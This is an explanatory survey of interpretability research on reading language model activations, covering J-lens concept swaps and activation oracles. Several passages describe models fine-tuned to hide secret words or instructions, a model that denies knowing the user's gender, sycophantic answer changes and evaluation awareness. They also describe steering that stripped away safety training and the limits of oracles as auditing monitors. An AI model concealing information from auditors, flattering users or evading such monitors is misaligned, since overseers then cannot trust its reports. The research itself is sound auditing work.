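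Smuggling is even less plausible if one swap produces the right answers to several questions. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, from "France" to "China", to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered all three correctly for China. They then tested four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions per category and twelve pairs of concepts per question. Swaps succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials. Doubling their strength, which removes twice as much of the old concept and adds twice as much of the new one, raised this to 101.

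Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. Success depended on how strongly the original concept's direction was present before the swap, which was strongest for countries and weakest for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or the J-lens vector for the word "four" may not match the direction the model uses to represent four. Either way, a weak readout before a swap suggests that the swap may fail.

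### How much of a concept the swap reaches

Typically, about 25 J-lens vectors stand out in any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together positive amounts of such a small number of these vectors. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside it.

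To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, the researchers built concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging activations as is done for persona vectors. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, then tried swapping concepts using each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer two-step questions.

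| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five words | New answer comes first in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the two-step questions, the J-space part held only 10–15% of the averaged vector's variation but worked as well as the J-lens vectors. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space, because later layers rebuilt the concept there. A probe can also read a concept accurately along a direction that lies mostly outside the J-space, which may be why directions that work well for reading a concept sometimes work poorly for changing an answer.

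Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small share of brain activity that people can describe, control and reason with. The comparison comes from global workspace theory, the idea that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

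### What the swap leaves unchanged

Much of what a model does seems not to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the accompanying question. Asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still noticed a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The lens had shown "Spanish" just as often in these last two tasks as in the first two.

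The swap applied only to the question, so the model could still take the language from the unedited passage. A second experiment made the swap at every position, using passages with lines of fixed width, where the model has to count characters to know where to break a line. It swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties. When asked for the length of a line, the model changed its answer from 46 to 65, but when it continued the text, it broke the lines in the same places. The lens had shown no numbers while the model was continuing the text, so there was little to swap. The model must represent the count somewhere to break its lines correctly, but the J-lens doesn't show where.

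Removing J-space content altogether provides the broadest evidence. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most extensive version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text were almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

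An unchanged answer after a swap is hard to interpret. The concept might be irrelevant to the answer, the model might represent it along a different direction, or the model might do the task automatically, without using the J-space. The researchers cannot predict which tasks need the J-space, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass it.

The readout is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The model may have nothing ready to put into words there, or the average Jacobian may describe those layers badly because they are so far from the output. One experiment that doesn't rely on the lens suggests that the boundary is at least partly real. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of the vectors for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the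 network, it jumped to one country or the other.

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) attribute part of the problem to the lens itself in *R-Lens*. They changed how derivatives pass backwards through the network, which reduces the build-up of errors. For example, the calculation treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses for open models. The resulting R-lens gives clearer readouts in early layers and detects some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely.

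Another limitation, at every layer, is that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. For a text about Greg the nurse and Laura the physicist, the lens might list "Greg", "nurse", "Laura" and "physicist" without showing who has which job, which propositional probes recover.

### Planted thoughts

Swaps change the model's answer to a question about something else, but a researcher can also ask the model directly what it is thinking about. The reply may be unrelated to its activations. Earlier researchers studying introspection dealt with this by planting a concept, so they knew what a correct report would be. They told the model that someone might have placed a thought in its activations, added the concept's vector while the model ran, and asked what it detected. Gong and colleagues note that these results are sensitive to the prompt and to how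 researchers inject the concept.

In their version, Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let the model name the thought. When they had planted no thought, the model's most likely word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the instructions. The researchers suspected that the model was taking its answer from the J-space at earlier positions.

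They therefore planted single J-lens vectors in the user's message. When they planted "lightning", the model reported lightning, and across 100 concepts it reported the planted one in most trials. The vector affected the output only where the model had to name the thought, so it wasn't simply making the model say the word.

About 1% of the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) in the middle layers seem to specialise in carrying J-space content from one token to another. Switching these heads off reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

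This is good evidence that a report can depend on an internal state and not just on the text, but weaker evidence of introspection in the everyday sense. Because the reply already claimed that there was a thought, the model could not say it had noticed nothing, and "elephant" was a false report. Even a truthful report could cover little of the model's internal state. When the researchers planted the part of a concept's vector that lies outside the J-space, which accounts for about 93% of the vector's variation, the model rarely reported the concept, even at several times the strength.

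In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) study models' self-reports about their training, not about their current activations. They trained a small add-on that makes a model state which behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, and found that it also works on models that other people had fine-tuned in very different ways.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has a direction for "black" but none for "black hole". Averaging the two tokens' directions would not help, because "hole black" would get the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues propose two workarounds.

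Their Template Lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words, many of them longer than one token. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to w and stop just before it. The researchers average the target model's activations at the end of these passages and calculate

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for the word and μ the average for all words. The difference μ_w − μ is a steering vector like those in the previous section. Σ is the covariance of the activations, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the two names with the J-lens did not work. But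 the Template Lens learns from moments when the model is about to say a word, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

The Oracle Lens uses two models and needs no list. Researchers train the first to turn any phrase into a direction of the template kind, then freeze it. The second, the oracle, reads an activation and proposes phrases, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the phrases' directions add up to something close to the activation. In the Tylenol example it produced "this dosage be toxic", which is considerably more informative than a list of words like "unsafe". On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations, after a rescaling like the one in the Template Lens. Because the first model stays frozen, the two cannot develop a private code, which Gurnee and colleagues suspect makes invented descriptions less likely.

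Both methods require a lot of preparation. Gong and colleagues estimate that the Template Lens takes 20–30 hours on an A100 GPU plus $1,500–2,000 in API fees, and that an Oracle Lens takes 2,000–4,000 hours for a single layer. Their own three-step method, Concept Lens, needs about six minutes of calibration for a model with 27 billion weights if a J-lens or R-lens already exists.

1. It takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens, such as "black", and has the target model complete them in the light of the prompt, which gives candidates such as "black hole".
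2. It tells the model to keep one candidate in mind and then shows it an unrelated sentence about Paris. Averaging the activations over that sentence, and subtracting what the sentence normally produces, gives a direction for the candidate.
3. It ranks the candidates by how closely their directions match the original activation.

On 2,400 questions with a hidden multi-token concept, across five open models, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. The Template Lens did so only 21.7% of the time, mainly because its list contained only about a quarter of the concepts. Finding the right candidate was harder than recognising it. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and the lens, and the Template Lens did so in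 68–81%, which narrowed the gap between them.

Given the prompt and the correct first token, the model completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time, so a candidate from the first step may reflect what fits the text rather than what the activation contains. The third step has to guard against this. To test it, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation. The ranking shifted to the concept that belonged to the new activation.

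In 16–59% of trials with swaps other than single-token ones, the replacement concept's answer entered the model's ten most likely answers and the original concept's answer dropped out. This test was easier than the one for single-token swaps, where the new answer had to rank first.

One example used two puzzles, one consistent and one with contradictory statements. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. Concept Lens showed "contradiction between the statements" for the second puzzle, so the model had apparently detected the contradiction but left it out of its answer.

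### Replications and criticism

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an independent assessment, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Its author considers the J-lens useful but limited, and expects it to help mainly with generating hypotheses about odd behaviour during audits. The author also distinguishes the J-space from the "cognitive space", saying that the J-space is meant to approximate the space where the model actually does its work. Gurnee and colleagues agree, and one of their measurements supports the distinction, since in some layers the network amplifies certain sparse-autoencoder features even more strongly than J-lens vectors.

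Results on small models are less favourable. A tutorial called *The Jacobian lens* tested a model with 0.8 billion weights. The J-lens beat the logit lens, but both scored close to zero on the two hardest sets of prompts. On one of them, poetry, the J-lens scored 0.039 and the logit lens 0.031, where 1 is perfect. The forum post *J-Lens* reports a failure to replicate on GPT-2, a much older model. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, and more data and tuning did not help.

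The GPT-2 result counts against the method only if the test looked for hidden intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, which they regard as an advantage. Small models may also have little of a J-space to find. The researchers studied large production models and do not know how the structure depends on size. *JLence* reimplements the method and its experiments on a Mac, using open models with up to 9 billion weights, so anyone with a good personal computer can look into this.

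Another criticism concerns novelty. *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical explainer, points out that Anthropic had already traced hidden multi-step reasoning, planned rhymes and multilingual processing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But that work produced a separate circuit diagram for each prompt, while the J-lens applies the same matrices to any text.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory, reviewed the work while it was in progress. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they find several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace, discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests. The comparison matters less for someone who only wants to query a model, because a swap from spider to ant is informative if the answer changes to 6, whether or not the model's workspace resembles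 a brain's.

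## Activation oracles: asking questions about an activation in plain English

A J-lens readout lists words without showing how they are related. To get sentences, which can show those relationships, several methods insert an activation into a language model's input as if it were a word, then have that model describe the activation or answer a question about it. A model used this way is called a verbaliser. With a good one, someone could ask "How old does the model think the user is?" without first training a probe for age.

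But a verbaliser also has its own knowledge and tendencies, so it can give a fluent, correct answer that depends little on the activation. Much of the research since 2025 has been about how often this happens.

### Pasting an activation into another prompt

The first verbalisers needed no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, ran a target model on one text and copied the activation at one layer and token. They then ran a model on a second prompt that contained a placeholder, and replaced the placeholder's activation with the copy:

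h̄ ← f(h)

Here h is the copied activation and h̄ is the one it replaces. The function f translates h between models if the second run uses a different model, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. After the replacement, the model continues through its remaining layers and writes text as usual. The logit lens is a special case in which h goes straight to the final layer.

The second prompt sets the question. To find out whom or what an activation represents, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt with three names, each followed by a short description, and then the placeholder. They tried it on "Diana, Princess of Wales" with Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, copying the activation at the last token of the name. Activations from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes Wales. The activation from layer 5 produced a description of the title held by the wife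 of the Prince of Wales, and the one from layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself. The model apparently processes the name gradually, starting from the end.

Other prompts are designed to extract a particular fact. For example, pasting the activation for "United States" over the x in "The largest city in x" should produce New York City. On 12 such tasks, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than linear probes on six and about as accurate on five. It named a company's chief executive correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. The comparison favored Patchscopes, because half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probes, and because Patchscopes was counted as correct if the answer appeared after pasting into any one of the model's layers.

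Pasting an activation can also change the model's answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 46 two-step questions, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", for which Vicuna could do each step separately. It answered 19.6% of the combined questions correctly, and 35.7% when told to think step by step. When the researchers took the activation at the end of the company's description and pasted it in just before that description, accuracy rose to 50%. They knew where each step began and could try every combination of layers, so the result shows that the method can work but not how well it would work on a new question.

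*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) describes a similar method developed at about the same time. Its second prompt is a conversation in which the user's message contains only placeholders and the assistant's reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message". LLaMA-2-70B-Chat then completes the reply.

One problem is that language models keep writing. Given an activation for Mount Everest, the model might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", although only the first two words came from the activation. SelfIE therefore gives each word a relevancy score:

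P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words)

Words that the model would have written anyway score close to zero.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao used passages from TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, to test whether SelfIE can read the state of a scene. Each passage described a series of actions, and the model had to choose which of two states an object was in at the end, so guessing would be right about half the time. The model was right 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

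Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that, in both methods, the layers after the replacement can add information. If the activation contains only "United States", the model can still look up the largest city during the second run. The answer "New York City" then shows that the city can be worked out from the activation, but not that the target model had already worked it out.

### Training a decoder

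A model that hasn't been trained to read activations also has trouble because an activation from the middle of the network looks different from the ones its early layers normally process. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, attribute the brittleness of untrained methods to this mismatch. They instead trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers.

For one training example, OpenAI's o1-preview writes an instruction ("Imagine you are a pirate"), a user's message ("What color is the sky?") and a reply ("It be blue, matey"). It also writes questions about the assistant's behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?", with the answer "Like a pirate". The target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, processes the text, and the researchers save its activations at layer 15. They then train the decoder, which starts as a copy of the target model, to give the answer when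 it receives these activations and the question. The dataset has 16,732 examples.

A decoder that receives the activations for the instruction can take a shortcut, because the word "pirate" is still easy to read from them. Pan and colleagues therefore often gave the decoder only the activations for the message, "What color is the sky?" These still contain some information about the pirate, because the message's tokens attend to the earlier instruction.

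On six tasks that ask for a fact about a person, country or company, the decoder was right about 70% of the time on average, compared with about 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes. Pan and colleagues took the probe figures from the Patchscopes paper, which measured them on GPT-J, an older model, so the difference in target models may explain some of the gap.

In a second test, the target model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous scientist, and the decoder received only the activations for the user's message. In one conversation the model, playing Claude Shannon, mentioned a codebreaker, which would also fit Alan Turing. When asked for the assistant's most famous discovery, the decoder answered "Developing information theory and entropy". Across 25 scientists, the decoder identified the right one 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, although GPT-4 could read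 both the message and the reply. But the answer was in an instruction that the target model had read, and the decoder's advantage was access to traces of it, while GPT-4 couldn't see the instruction at all.

The decoder also works in the other direction, for set queries. Pan and colleagues fix a question and a desired answer, then calculate which change to the activation a would make the decoder more likely to give that answer:

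a ← a + η ∂ log p(answer | a, question) / ∂a

where η is the step size. The Othello researchers used a probe's output to edit the board in much the same way, but here the target can be any sentence, such as "Be an unbiased person". In practice, Pan and colleagues passed the change on to the target model's weights, so it lasted beyond a single run.

The effect on bias was small. The share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version fell from 64.3% to 60.9%, whereas prompting it to be unbiased raised the share to 67.9%. The effect on safety training was much larger. After Pan and colleagues steered the model towards being a rogue biologist, hacker or chemist, it gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests in their test and to 26 of 30 harmless ones. Before steering, it gave no harmful answers to either set.

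They also warn that this kind of training may teach a decoder to hallucinate. The correct answers describe the text that produced an activation, and nobody knows how much of that information the activation contains. If a question asks about information the activation lacks, training rewards the decoder for guessing well.

### The activation oracle recipe

LatentQA's training covered a narrow range of questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to train a verbaliser that could handle questions very different from those in its training data, and called the result an activation oracle. It is a copy of the target model with a small trained add-on. A typical input looks like this:

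Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

Each question mark before the question is a placeholder for one activation, and the number tells the oracle which layer of the target model the activations came from. Near the start of the oracle's network, at layer 1, the researchers add each activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the added part exactly as long as h. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), then h′ = (3, 9). Using v = (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size. It can therefore take activations from any layer, or differences between activations, without separate adjustment. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it, but when Karvonen and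 colleagues tried this, the activations grew too large during training.

The training data consists of three parts:

- LatentQA's questions about an assistant's instructions.
- Yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- Context prediction, in which the oracle receives between one and 20 activations and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them. This needs no labels, so any text will do.

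The training data contains about a million examples in total. Training took 10 hours on an H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers also trained an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5.

To see whether variety matters as well as quantity, they compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples. The mixture with context prediction did better on most tests, and the full set of one million examples did better still. Context prediction therefore seems useful, but it also teaches the oracle to reconstruct nearby text, which makes its answers harder to interpret.

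### The hidden word

The best-known test of an oracle is based on the party game Taboo. It uses 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned, each to help the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it.

1. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that tries to get the secret out of it. The model's response does not reveal the word.
2. They save the activations from the prompt.
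3. They insert these into the oracle's placeholders and ask for the secret word.

Nothing in the prompt points to "tree", so the oracle could not get the answer by reconstructing the text. It was trained only on activations from the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned copies. If it answers "tree" reliably, the information must have come from the fine-tuned model's weights through the activations.

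The oracle was right 21% of the time. The best previous white-box method, which was based on the logit lens, was right 4% of the time.

In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B received an instruction in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The model had learned to follow such instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best white-box alternative. A text-only method did better than both by having the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is", which the model often completed.

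The third secret was the user's gender, which the model used in its answers but denied knowing. The oracle did better than all the alternatives on this test. In a fourth test, the oracle had to help work out what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. Karvonen and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. It did as well as a specialised method tuned over about 100 trials. Both averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the right subject, such as risky financial advice.

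*Activation Oracles*, in its 2026 ICML conference version, summarises these results as matching or beating the best overall baseline on three of the four tasks. Several of its authors work at Anthropic, whose own account of the research emphasises ease of use. The oracle needed one question, while some competing methods needed several steps designed for each task.

### Does the answer come from the activation?

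A few months before the oracle paper, *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether tests of verbalisers showed what they seemed to show. The paper uses "privileged information" to mean facts about a model that are accessible only by examining its internals. Li and colleagues repeated the six fact tasks from LatentQA, then gave the same questions to an ordinary model that received the original text but no activations.

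| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The text-only model did at least as well as the decoder. If a passage mentions LeBron James and the question is which sport he plays, any capable model can answer "basketball" from the name, so a correct answer from a verbaliser is no evidence that the target model was representing basketball.

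The verbaliser isn't given the text, but it may be able to recover it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstructions, without the activations, to another model and asked it the same questions. When the reconstructions came from the activations of all the tokens in a passage, this model's average accuracy was about the same as the LatentQA decoder's. Researchers now use the term text inversion for cases where the verbaliser reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from those words instead of from the target model's interpretation of them.

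These two experiments show that the six tasks can't be used to determine whether verbalisers rely on text inversion. To test this, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of biographies of invented people, and fine-tuned a target model on it so that only the target model would know each person's favourite food or country of origin.

In the first version, the facts suited the names, and the decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. But the text-only model, which had never seen the biographies, got 36% right by guessing from the names. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts between people. Accuracy fell to a few percent on most questions, and the answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so the verbaliser was apparently still guessing from the names. In the third version, the researchers invented both the people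 and the facts, and the LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes got nothing right.

The information was in the activations, since a linear probe reached 25% on a larger set of made-up people, where guessing would give about 10%. The decoder still scored zero on that set, even after training on biographies from the same invented world. Some of the gap could be because the probe only had to choose among at most ten answers it had been trained on, while the decoder had to write out an invented word.

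Karvonen and colleagues responded to this challenge using their own copy of the shuffled dataset. They ran the fine-tuned model on "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food and other details. On open models, the oracle's accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbaliser. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, although the choice of training mixture had no clear effect there. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the target models themselves had learned the facts unreliably, answering over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but doing little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

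The PersonaQA and Taboo answers can't come from the prompt, so oracles do more than restate the input, contrary to the strongest version of the criticism of verbalisers. But these answers are right only 14% and 21% of the time on open models, and an auditor who doesn't know the correct answer has no obvious way to tell which ones to believe.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for a world-model requires a simple readout, and an oracle, however accurate, is about as complex as a readout can be. Anthropic concedes that oracles "might be too expressive", and gives the example of a user who drops several hints that he is Irish. The target model may have represented each hint without combining them. An oracle could make the inference itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish, which would be a mistake for a read query even if the user is Irish.

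### Trying oracles on safety questions

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a 2026 paper by Jakkli and colleagues, tested the oracles that Karvonen's team released for the Qwen3 models. Many answers were too vague to check, and when pushed for detail, the oracles confabulated, meaning they made specific, confident claims that were false.

Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks on which text inversion would not help. The oracles scored at or near chance on all of them.

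- Given the activations for an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict the answer before the target model wrote it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem.
- The target model had changed its answer to agree with the user, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning without such influence.
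- A logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information. The oracle could not identify what was confusing the target model.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from near the activation. In another experiment, they asked the oracles about topics that Chinese models are trained to avoid. Since the oracle is a copy of such a model, it also contains the censored facts, and its answers came mostly from those rather than from the activations. To detect this, Jakkli and colleagues recommend asking the oracle the same question without any activations.

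The oracles could still detect that someone was steering the model before the effect showed in its text, and they did reasonably well when choosing among a few plausible explanations. The paper presents its findings as significant evidence against using the current oracles as general safety tools, but considers the problems fixable.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the oracles' flaws in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Karvonen was a co-author, so this is partly a reply from the oracles' own developers. They dispute the result on agreeing with the user. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which makes them right half the time on a balanced test, but the probability they give to "Yes" is still informative. On a similar task, the original oracle had 50% accuracy but an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example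 scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

That is good evidence that the oracle extracts something from the activations, but it is less helpful to someone who asks a single question and reads "No". To use the probabilities, an auditor needs to know what counts as a high score, which usually requires some examples with known answers.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They thought the LatentQA questions encouraged vagueness because the answers were often hard to find in the activations. For their new dataset, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also took the context-prediction texts from the target model's own reasoning instead of web pages,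 supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the injection.

The results come from AObench, a new set of tests that covers hidden words, sycophancy, missing information, vagueness and invented details, among other things. One of its cleanest tests gives activations from identical tokens in different contexts to the oracle. If the oracle only recovers the tokens, its answers will be the same, so any meaningful difference must come from something else in the activations.

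The combined changes raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single gain. At first, the new questions also led to more invented details, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. Stronger injection then raised the score for avoiding such inventions from 79% to 85%. They still call the gains in capability "marginal" and say the main improvement is that the oracles are more pleasant to use.

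Their experiments also suggest that an existing oracle gives better answers when it receives more activations. When they asked why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched the score the target model got when asked the same question with the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. Supplying more activations also reduced the number of invented details.

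When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for specific tasks, the oracles usually matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. This falls a little short of Anthropic's hope that oracles would serve as probes "on demand", with the researcher writing a question instead of collecting examples, because these oracles still needed training on the task. Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same questions with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still help show what a particular activation contains, but it would have no advantage over a model that reads the text for monitoring.

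They recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, especially for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. Otherwise, reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same insight.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe by Choi and colleagues for Qwen3.6-27B. The recipe inserts activations from every layer of the target model into the corresponding layer of the oracle, and more than a third of its training data consists of questions about the user. Bauer and colleagues expect that starting from a natural language autoencoder, a different kind of verbaliser, will eventually work better than starting from context prediction.

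### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on a suspect model's own activations can make the oracle worse at finding what that model is hiding.

They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B on five Taboo words, including "leaf" and "moon". Some versions gave hints about the secret word and others refused to discuss it. They then trained an oracle on each version and compared it with one trained on the original model. The table shows how often each kind of oracle identified the secret word in hint-giving models that had been fine-tuned only on the game.

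| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was therefore bad at finding "leaf", but could often still find "moon" in another model. All the oracles did worse on models that refused, and the differences between them were smaller, but training an oracle on the model it was tested on still gave no reliable advantage.

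Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracle even when the oracle failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva trace the failure to changes that training made in the oracle's middle-to-late layers, which turn the information it has extracted into an answer. A plausible explanation is that "leaf" left a trace in almost every training activation, whatever the text was about. A signal that is always present doesn't help to tell one text from another, so the oracle could learn to ignore it without doing worse in training.

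For a fine-tuned model, the solution is to use an oracle trained on the original. That may not help if the trait was present from the start, because there is no version without the trait to train on. Bauer and colleagues list training on fine-tuned models as a promising way to make oracles better at detecting what fine-tuning has changed. Bersia and Gaintseva's results suggest that anyone who tries this should check for such blind spots.

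### How much to trust an answer

The 94% in the table is much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported for the same game. The two tests used different target models and words, and Bersia and Gaintseva took activations from the models' replies, which included hints. Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. With Qwen3.6-27B, an oracle found 41% of the hidden words from activations three-quarters of the way through the network, but only 6% from activations halfway through. You therefore can't infer much about an oracle's answer to a particular question from a general accuracy figure.

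An auditor needs a confidence score for each answer. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of producing these scores. The comparison used 20 hidden words and four oracles with between 8 and 27 billion weights each.

The most obvious way to measure the oracle's confidence is to ask for it on a scale from 0 to 100. This gave no useful signal on any of the four. In one example with the hidden word "blue", the oracle gave a right answer and a wrong answer, both with a stated confidence of 100%. With the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, average confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. It worked better to make the oracle choose one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and read the probabilities of the labels.

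The best method requires a list of possible answers. Torrielli and colleagues calculate how probable the oracle finds each of the 20 candidate words, p(w), and divide by the total:

c(w) = p(w) / Σ p(w′)

The oracle can instead score each word in a fixed list. The word with the highest score is its answer, and the score is its confidence. This method separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other. It also made every oracle more accurate, in one case more than doubling the accuracy. When an oracle writes freely, generic words such as "secret" take up probability that would otherwise go to the hidden word. A fixed list prevents this by leaving those words out.

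*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment". It compares the oracle's scores for the two words, with the options presented in both orders.

Often there is no such list. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question 20 times with some randomness and using the share of answers that agree as the confidence estimate. For the two "blue" examples, this gave 75% confidence in the right answer and 10% in the wrong one. Five hidden words with known answers were enough to choose the amount of randomness. With more such examples, one can rescale the probability of a single answer to work just as well, which requires generating one answer instead of 20.

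Bauer and colleagues filter their oracle's answers by agreement. The oracle named the hidden word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but this excluded about four-fifths of the cases.

An oracle's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, an oracle that responds to every arithmetic problem with the same few numbers could give matching answers most of the time. Running the oracle without activations helps detect this. If it gives the same answer with equal confidence when the placeholders are empty, the answer did not come from the target model.

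## Natural language autoencoders: the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

An activation oracle answers questions, and a question can give away the answer. If an auditor asks whether the target model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. Often the auditor doesn't know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbaliser that takes one activation, without a question, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.

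*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method and its use in Anthropic's pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Its descriptions of the model's activations led the auditors to a batch of faulty training data, among other things. Many details in the descriptions were false, so the researchers checked their main findings by other means.

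### Checking a description by working backwards

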